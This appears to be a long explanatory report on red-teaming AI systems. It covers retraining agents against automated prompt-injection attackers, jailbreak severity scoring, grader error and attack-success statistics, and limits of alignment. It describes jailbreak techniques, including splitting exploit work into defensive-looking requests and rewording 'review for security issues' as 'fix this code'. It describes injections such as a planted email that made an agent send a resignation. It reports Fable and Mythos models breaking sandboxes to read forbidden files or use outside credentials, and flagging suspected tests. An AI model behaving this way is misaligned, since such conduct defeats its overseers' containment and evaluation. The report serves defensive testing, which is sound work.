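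Old attacks are still worth keeping, because a team that runs only attacks tailored to a new defence can miss ones that work better. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with each of the three methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks written for the undefended model did better than attacks tailored to the defence. They suspect that some defences gave misleading feedback to the search for attacks without making the model much safer.

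### Deciding what to fix

Triage means deciding which findings to repair and in what order. According to Gavish, staff at Google reproduce each new attack, check whether they have seen it before, label its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. For the email assistant, the team might ask what the company could lose, whether a stranger could carry out the attack, how often it works, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

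Some findings turn out to be less serious when reviewed. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, to attack known software flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reviews them. In one, the model had only identified and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working attack, and four produced one only with help from a weaker model.

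Anthropic expects that weaker models alone could have done as much. That may be right, but the company was assessing attacks on its own product. Even if Anthropic is right, the technique belongs in the catalogue, because splitting up a task could matter more when a more capable model produces the pieces.

### Quick fixes and retraining

The fastest repairs change ordinary software. Gavish explains that Google can quickly alter the rules for when Gemini asks for confirmation, which links it may show, and which tools it may use in sequence. Engineers can also block a specific pattern of text. Meanwhile, a program generates variations on a new attack, and Google uses some to retrain its filters and sets others aside to test the filters.

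Changing the prompt can also be quick and sometimes very effective. Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to expose private information. Against the tree of attacks through the calendar, the warning reduced the attack success rate on the older Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, while retraining alone had left the rate on Gemini 2.5 at 94.6%. Combining retraining with the warning reduced it to 6.2%. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. Nasr and colleagues later broke other defences that rely on prompts, so the low success rate may not hold against a stronger attacker.

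OpenAI retrains its models against an automated attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how it did this for the agent in Atlas, a browser that can click and type on the user's behalf:

1. A language model, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
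3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that it currently fails to resist.
5. Staff also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, safety instructions and other safeguards.

In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. By the time OpenAI published its post in December 2025, it had sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became.

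Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for repairing Phi-3, a family of small language models. One team prepared safety examples, trained the models on them and ran benchmarks. A separate red team then attacked the most promising versions, posing both as ordinary users who asked directly for harmful content and as more skilled users who tried public jailbreaks. Its findings determined the next round of training examples.

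After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to prompts the red team had used. Like the rerun of old attacks on Gemini, this may overstate the improvement, because the red team's findings had also shaped the training. Microsoft compared the models only before and after the whole process, so the result doesn't show how much more repeated rounds helped than one large round would have. The red team later found that one of the Phi-3.5 models was still vulnerable to role-play attacks spread over several messages, in all four languages the team tested.

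A retest should also check that the product still handles ordinary requests. On a public test, the model Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe requests but also 26.4% of safe ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% of unsafe requests and 12.4% of safe ones. Which is better depends on the product. A shop's chatbot, for example, would be of little use if it refused a quarter of reasonable questions.

### One quarter with the email assistant

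The following example of one quarter is invented to show how the steps fit together. The company requires an employee to approve any file before the assistant sends it outside. The three-person red team starts with its 500 stored messages, sending each one to the assistant 20 times whenever the model changes.

| Week | What happened | What the team found | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier replaced the model | The assistant tried to send a file in 12 of 10,000 old attacks, down from 90, but new attacks worked in 5 of 20 tasks | Retrained the company's filter on the new attacks | Fresh attacks worked in 2 of 20 tasks |
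| 5 | The calendar connector gained a tool for editing events | An invitation made the assistant copy confidential discounts into an event that an outsider could read, in 31 of 100 attempts | Blocked edits to events with outside guests | None of 300 attempts worked, but neither did some ordinary requests |
| 9 | A researcher published a new way to hide text in attachments | It changed a summary in 2 of 200 attempts, and no data left the company | Postponed until the next filter update | Not yet |
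| 11 | An employee approved a customer list for a former auditor | The assistant had followed an old request in a forwarded thread | Added the recipient's company to the approval window | Two of ten employees still approved a wrong recipient |

The approval rule limited the damage in week 1 because the assistant could only ask to send a file. It gave no protection in week 5 because the assistant wrote the discounts into a calendar event instead of sending a file, much as Gemini did in Google's tests. The company blocked this route within an hour by changing a setting.

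That repair also stopped salespeople from using the assistant to move meetings with customers, so the company replaced the ban with an approval step. The team then ran its 300 attempts again and spent a day looking for ways around the new step, because testers learn very little from repeating an attack that a rule already blocks.

The week 11 failure needed a different kind of test because no attacker was involved and the weak point was an employee who clicked without reading. The team asked ten colleagues to handle a batch of realistic requests, and two made the same mistake. This finding and the attachment trick from week 9 were still open at the end of the quarter. The team added examples of all four failures to its regression set.

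### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

A dispute over triage shut down one of the world's most powerful AI models for more than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave a small group of security partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Filters checked Fable's conversations for dangerous requests and sent those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they acted in less than 5% of sessions on average.

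Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way past the filters. They gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, quoted in Willison (2026).

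On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Suspending Fable 5 access* cites an Axios report in which an administration official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears. The official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the release.

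According to Techzine, Moussouris says that she was the only outside expert to read the researchers' report and that no jailbreak had occurred. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a similar argument. In one instance, Fable had produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, all of them produced the same demonstration. Weaker models could also find the flaws that Fable had found.

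This was a jailbreak by the usual definition, since Fable had refused nearly the same request when it was worded differently. But the government's response makes sense only if the technique gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the public evidence suggests it didn't. The episode also shows how hard it is to filter such requests. A programmer has to find a security flaw before fixing it, and a script that tests the fix may also show how to trigger the flaw.

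Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

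Later versions loosened the filters again. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so much of what Fable 5 did in the Amazon tests is now permitted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. In hindsight, the June repair got the model back online but mainly blocked useful work that the company soon chose to allow.

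### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft Anthropic published after Fable's return covers only jailbreaks used for cyberattacks and scores them on four questions.

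| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| How many different attacks does it help with? | A single software flaw | Many targets and types of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
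| How easily can an attacker learn of it? | It took months of specialist work and remains secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no repair is possible soon, but may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, the scoring stops and the level is 0.

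The Amazon technique would therefore be at or near level 0 by Anthropic's account of the evidence. That seems fair, but Anthropic helped write the scale, which supports its side of the dispute. The first question is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would have to compare the jailbroken model with every other tool an attacker might use.

Severity scores can go out of date too. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A red team should therefore record the date with each severity score.

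Anthropic has started using the scale, and its September system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is one company applying its own draft rather than the shared standard it proposed. Anthropic also opened its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Some reports lead to disagreement. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced another jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic denied it was real. A scale could at least help the two sides say what they disagree about.

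### When one safeguard weakens another

A filter that makes jailbreaks harder can make prompt injection easier. When Fable's filters pass a request to Opus 4.8, any text that a stranger has planted in the conversation also goes to that older model, which may be easier to hijack.

Anthropic found signs of this in tests by Gray Swan. Gray Swan had an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, then repeated the test with an attacker that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The last column shows the results with an added filter that checks for planted instructions.

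| Target | Older attacker succeeded | Stronger attacker succeeded | Stronger attacker succeeded despite the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Every success by the stronger attacker against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. The attacker never hijacked Fable in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered directly, so testing Fable alone would have missed all the successful attacks. Fable may still be vulnerable, because the attacks most likely to work may also be the ones most likely to trigger the filters and go to Opus.

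A fixed set of attacks had not revealed the problem. On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public contests, the success rate was close to zero whether Fable 5.1 or the fallback model answered. Anthropic notes that the stronger attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which real attackers could not do, so the percentages probably overstate the everyday risk. It says it is working on how the filters interact.

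The owner of the email assistant should ask the supplier whether a second model ever takes over. If one does, the red team needs tests that trigger the switch.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Automated attackers can find weaknesses much faster than engineers can fix them. If the email assistant's team found 12 weaknesses a month and the company fixed eight, 48 would remain unfixed after a year. Some fixes would depend on the supplier, since the company can't retrain a model it doesn't own.

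The backlog may look smaller once the team sorts its findings by technique. The best repairs stop a whole group of attacks. For instance, removing the assistant's permission to edit shared events blocks every attack that needs that permission, including attacks nobody has written yet.

It is unclear whether repairs eventually catch up. During 2026, Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find ordinary software bugs in Firefox. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet the latest model, Mythos 5.2, roughly doubled its predecessor's results on the project's measures of discovery. So the list of known bugs can shrink while others remain that only a better tool can find. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its repeated tests of GPT-5.6.

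A company that can't repair flaws as fast as it finds them has to choose which to leave unrepaired. It can accept a small risk, as the email assistant's team did with the attachment trick, or switch off a feature until a repair is ready. It should also reserve some of its testing time for repairs, because finding new attacks is of little use if the dangerous flaws found the week before are still unrepaired.

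### Safe places to test

An agent under attack may do real damage during the test. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that tests of its agents had affected real websites. A careless test of the email assistant could send hundreds of strange messages to actual customers or leak the list the team was trying to protect.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can act without reaching anything outside. The email assistant's sandbox might contain invented customers, a mail server that records messages but never delivers them, and saved copies of web pages. The test accounts should have no passwords or access tokens that work elsewhere. If the team gives each invented customer a unique name, a simple search of the outgoing mail will show whether the assistant tried to send any of the customer list.

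Sandboxes can fail to contain a model, however. An outside tester found that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, and then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The company improved the isolation in one of its own automated tests and added a monitor to detect escapes. Two of the test's tasks stopped working in the stricter environment, so Anthropic replaced them with seven new ones.

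Newer models may be less inclined to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic tested several in a deliberately weakened one on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they couldn't solve without escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An artificial mailbox with obviously fake customers could cause the same problem, so testing there may be safer but reveal less about how a model behaves with real customers.

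### Duties to retest

Developers chose to do most of the retesting described so far. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share each new safeguard so the government could test it independently. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

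The EU goes further in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter of the July 2025 text applies to models that could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must update their risk report on such a model if further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or something else seriously undermines the earlier assessment. For their most capable models, they must generally send an updated report at least every six months.

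These triggers closely resemble the ones a red team would choose for itself, but they apply to the model's developer. A company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model can't assume that the developer's retest covered its own calendar, files or approval window. Six months is also a long time for a product whose connectors may change every few weeks.

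## How can results be compared when everything changes?

Suppose the supplier of the email assistant's model reports that attacks succeed 1% of the time, while the company's own red team measures 5%. Connecting the model to mail and files may have made it easier to attack, or the two teams may have measured different things. To find out which, the company would need to know which version of the model each team attacked and with what settings, which attacks they used, and how many tries they allowed. It would also need to know how skilled the attackers were, what they could see, and who or what judged the replies.

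Any one of these details can change a result a lot. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with whole conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that conversational attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but 43.5% of the time with its reasoning mode on. The kind of attack also reversed some rankings. Single-message attacks succeeded more often against Amazon's Nova Micro (64.9%) than against Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18.1%), but conversational attacks succeeded less often against Nova Micro (30.9%) than against Gemini 3 Pro (73.3%).

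### Counting the tries

If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to about 63%. One team could therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same model and the same attack.

Some published comparisons have given one attack many more attempts than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. The researchers then sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more random. The model gave a harmful answer at least once to 83%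 of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different grader. A new attack should be considered an advance only if it does better than simply repeating the request.

Real tries are often not independent. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some attacks or scenarios are much easier than others. In the extreme case, an attack that always works in 5% of scenarios and never works in the rest has a 5% success rate after one try and still 5% after 100. An attacker who learns from each failure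 may do better than the formula predicts. Red teams should therefore measure success at the number of tries they care about, rather than calculate it from the one-try rate.

The number of tries also affects how far apart two models seem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports some results per attempt and others over several attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That makes Nemotron look about 41 times as easy to hijack. If the attacks were independent, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%, making the ratio more than 100.

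### When every attack fails

A team whose attacks all fail can still calculate how high the true success rate might be. The probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

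Teams can easily choose too large an n. Suppose the email assistant's team sends its 500 stored messages 20 times each, and all 10,000 attempts fail. The formula gives a bound of 0.03% if the attempts are independent. But 20 copies of a message may all fail for the same reason, so a safer n for estimating how often new messages of the same kind would work is 500, which gives 0.6%. If the messages use only 12 techniques and the team wants to know how often a new technique would work, n is 12 and the bound is about 22%. Even the 22% bound assumes that the team's techniques are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

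Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change someone's mind about a model's failure rate. If the model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean run of 458 prompts raises the odds of the lower rate tenfold. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on AdvBench raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.3, and a tenfold increase would take about 4,600 prompts. Fixed benchmarks can therefore support claims about common failures, but for very rare ones the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical.

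More revealing attacks can help more than extra prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a procedure that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. If it would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, a failure doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have. The email assistant's team could check its own attacks on a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off, since attacks that fail there too can't show whether the filter works.

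### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that tests different companies' models with the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how they assembled 67 building blocks of attack, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play.
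- 21 additions strengthen it, for example with a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations change its form, for example by encoding it or turning it into a picture.
- 6 follow-up messages ask the model for more after its first reply.

These blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more and, if it passed again, on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

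| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The expert had half as many combinations as the random search, so comparing raw counts understates how much expert guidance helped. On Gemini, 46% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds the two searches together in its totals of 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini.) Both searches did best against the same models in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Random search may therefore be good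 enough for ranking models, but it greatly understates what a skilled attacker can do.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires safeguards that prevent any known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds it covers from reliably getting dangerous help from the model. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use, such as filters on requests and replies and monitors that check the model's reasoning. A developer whose model fails could therefore have prevented the weaknesses. The standard leaves out many kinds of attack, so a model can meet it and still be insecure.

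### What does a jailbreak cost?

The $58 for Grok is what the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but may want to be sure it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones with about 100 tests. This estimate also counts each near-identical jailbreak as less than one.

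The estimated price depends heavily on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a simple average of $24 and a second estimate of $206, while an attacker who skipped the screening would pay $954. The order of the models stayed the same under different assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they had none to divide by and used the 3/n rule instead. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, at most about three in 1,000 are likely to be universal jailbreaks. An attacker would then need to test at least 333 combinations, on average, to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the lower bound of about $14,200.

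That bound is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the bound. The bound also depends on how many combinations the researchers tried, and another 1,000 failures would roughly double it. The bound was the same for both models, so it can't show which is harder to break.

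Timm and colleagues say a model with no universal jailbreak in these tests is not necessarily secure. They left out attacks that adapt to their target because these cost too much to run at this scale. The UK AI Security Institute does adapt its attacks, which probably helps explain why it found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI didn't. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The tests covered only chat, not agents, and the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

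### When the grader is wrong

Large tests usually rely on a language model to judge the replies, and its mistakes can make one system look safer than another. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will be, on average,

t × s + f × (1 − s)

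In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the grader correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader misses 24% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but misses 10% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second. Testers therefore need both error rates for each system, not just the grader's overall accuracy.

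FAR.AI deserves credit for measuring and publishing its grader's errors. Five of its red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand, and colleagues re-examined the 84 cases in which those labels differed from the grader's. The grader had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successful.

Those errors matter because a jailbreak must reach the 75% threshold to count as universal. One that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, so it might not qualify. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a perfect biological jailbreak might score only 67%. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, perhaps partly because the grader was strict. But the one-third figure comes from only 60 replies. The grader may also miss fewer of the most complete answers, since an expert-built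 set produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues say these errors don't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, because the grader missed about the same share of jailbreaks on both. But they can't tell how often the grader misses jailbreaks on the Anthropic and OpenAI models, because the 200 replies they checked from those companies' earlier models contained no real jailbreaks.

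False alarms matter more when successful attacks are rare. At FAR.AI's false-alarm rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail 2.3% of the time. On the Frontier Hazard Tracker, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If Gray Swan's grader had the same false-alarm rate as FAR.AI's, all of Astra's apparent failures could be false alarms. A team that measures success rates this low should have people read every reported success.

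Test prompts can also be mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did. A model that answers such prompts may get a bad score without doing anything wrong.

### Four ways to measure robustness

| Measure | Best use | Main weakness |
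|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Comparing versions of one system under the same test | Changes with the attacks, tries and grader |
| Expert time | Showing how hard the best-defended systems are to break | Depends on a few people and what they already know |
| Cost | Comparing safeguards with an attacker's budget | Depends on the toolkit and on model prices |
| Variety of techniques | Showing how many separate weaknesses need repair | Someone must decide when two attacks count as the same |

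Success rate is the easiest measure to repeat, but it stops being useful once every good system scores near zero. The time experts need to break a system can still separate those systems, as when the UK AI Security Institute's time to break a model rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. But few organisations have such experts, and experts get faster with practice. Cost puts human and automated attacks on one scale, though it falls whenever computing gets cheaper, even if the safeguards haven't changed. Variety matters most to the people making repairs because thousands of successful attacks may share a few tricks, as the PIPETTE study found.

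None of these measures shows how bad a successful attack would be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating that severity, using the same four questions as Anthropic's earlier scale. The group is taking comments on the draft until December 21, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Ratings on either scale can go out of date as other tools improve.

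The four measures also don't account for usefulness. A chatbot that refused everything would tie for first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which includes no harmless requests. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's filters blocked all of them before the model could reply, but the filters have also blocked harmless coding requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* deals with this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reporting two scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

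The email assistant's team could report several figures together: the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded after one try and after 20, the number of distinct techniques that worked, the hours needed to find a new one, and the share of ordinary requests the assistant still completed. Cisco also recommends publishing a separate success rate for each type of attack and holding back a model if its rate for certain attacks rises by more than three percentage points. That threshold is harder to apply. Cisco held only about 97 conversations per model on average, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and a three-point rise could be due to chance.

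### Fixed tests and changing tests

A test becomes easy if it never changes, but changing it every month makes it impossible to see a trend in the scores. In one update to its leaderboard, the security company CalypsoAI generated 10,000 attack prompts and added a technique that disguises harmful requests as mathematics problems. Average security scores fell by 12.5%. Readers could easily have taken the drop as a sign of weaker models rather than a harder test, although some of the models were also new or updated.

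A red team can avoid this by keeping a fixed core of tests to track trends and a second set that it regularly replaces. When it replaces the second set, it should run the new attacks on both the old system and the new one. The table gives invented success rates for two versions of the email assistant.

| Version of the assistant | Spring attacks | Summer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 12% | 30% |
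| Summer | 7% | 18% |

The assistant became harder to attack, but the attacks improved even more. If the team reported only the current attacks on the current assistant, readers would see only a rise in the success rate from 12% to 18%. The team has to fill in all four cells before the supplier withdraws the old model. It should also save every reply so that it can rescore the old replies when it adopts a better grader.

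Benchmark publishers have begun to do parts of this. Gray Swan numbers the versions of its benchmarks, publishes a list of changes, keeps the test items private, and collects new attacks through public contests. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops benchmarks, plans to revise its jailbreak categories as new ones appear while keeping results comparable over time. It also reports a "resilience gap", the difference between a system's score under attack and its ordinary safety score. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack.

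FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 with the same expert-built attacks. It found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains had about as many as before or more. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences improve, so anyone comparing a later model with these two will need to check that the later model was also tested under version 1.0.

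## Can red teams get ahead of attackers?

A red team can't find every attack before someone else does, but it can make attacks harder and help developers design systems in which a successful attack does little harm. Such designs work much better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks.

### The economics of attack and defence

Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team argue that technical advances alone can't "solve" AI safety, because people make mistakes and an attacker with enough resources can break into any system. They don't expect the work of securing AI to be finished, and think the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Repeated testing and repair can raise that cost, and so can laws that require good security or punish attackers. When they wrote in 2025, most models were cheap to jailbreak, but FAR.AI's later prices suggest that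 this is no longer true of the best-defended ones.

An attack that someone can reuse is profitable if

n × p × V > D + n × c

where D is the cost of developing it, c the cost of each use, n the number of targets, p the chance of success against each one, and V the gain from each success. Suppose a fraudster would pay $10,000 to develop a hidden message that makes email assistants leak customer lists. Sending it costs almost nothing, it works 5% of the time, and a list is worth $2,000. Each target is then worth $100 on average, so the attack makes a profit only if the message can go to more than 100 companies.

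A red team that removes the cheap attacks raises D. Better filters lower p, and limiting what the assistant can send lowers V. If the supplier repairs the weakness quickly, the fraudster may never reach the hundredth company. But high costs may not deter a spy agency or a group that wants help with a weapon, because they may value success far more than a fraudster does.

### What theory rules out

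Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite theoretical work to argue that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved something narrower, about kinds of behaviour rather than particular outputs. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

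P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model produces a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities for the bad and good parts, and α is the bad part's initial share. A prompt made of sentences typical of the bad part shifts the model towards that part. If β measures how strongly each sentence does this on average, the number of sentences needed is at most

[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

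where ε is how far the model's behaviour may still be from the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Experiments on Llama models gave estimates of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, about 2.4 sentences are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence, as does generating a thousand replies and choosing the best-behaved one.

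The proof assumes that the bad part keeps some share of the mixture, however small, and behaves badly after any prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, that nobody adjusts the model's internal workings while it answers, and that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. The theorem wouldn't apply to a model whose training had removed a behaviour completely.

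Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the model's next sentence and ignores any separate filter that blocks the reply. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can extract pages of correct instructions for a weapon. The proof also builds its prompt from the bad part of the model, which nobody can separate from the rest of a real model. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable, and prompting the original with a few of the copy's sentences made it disagreeable too. Disagreeableness is much milder than the behaviour that worries most red teams.

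Vassilev (2026), a scientist at NIST, reached a related conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. He adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, and concluded that no set of guardrails can block every undesirable prompt while letting acceptable ones through.

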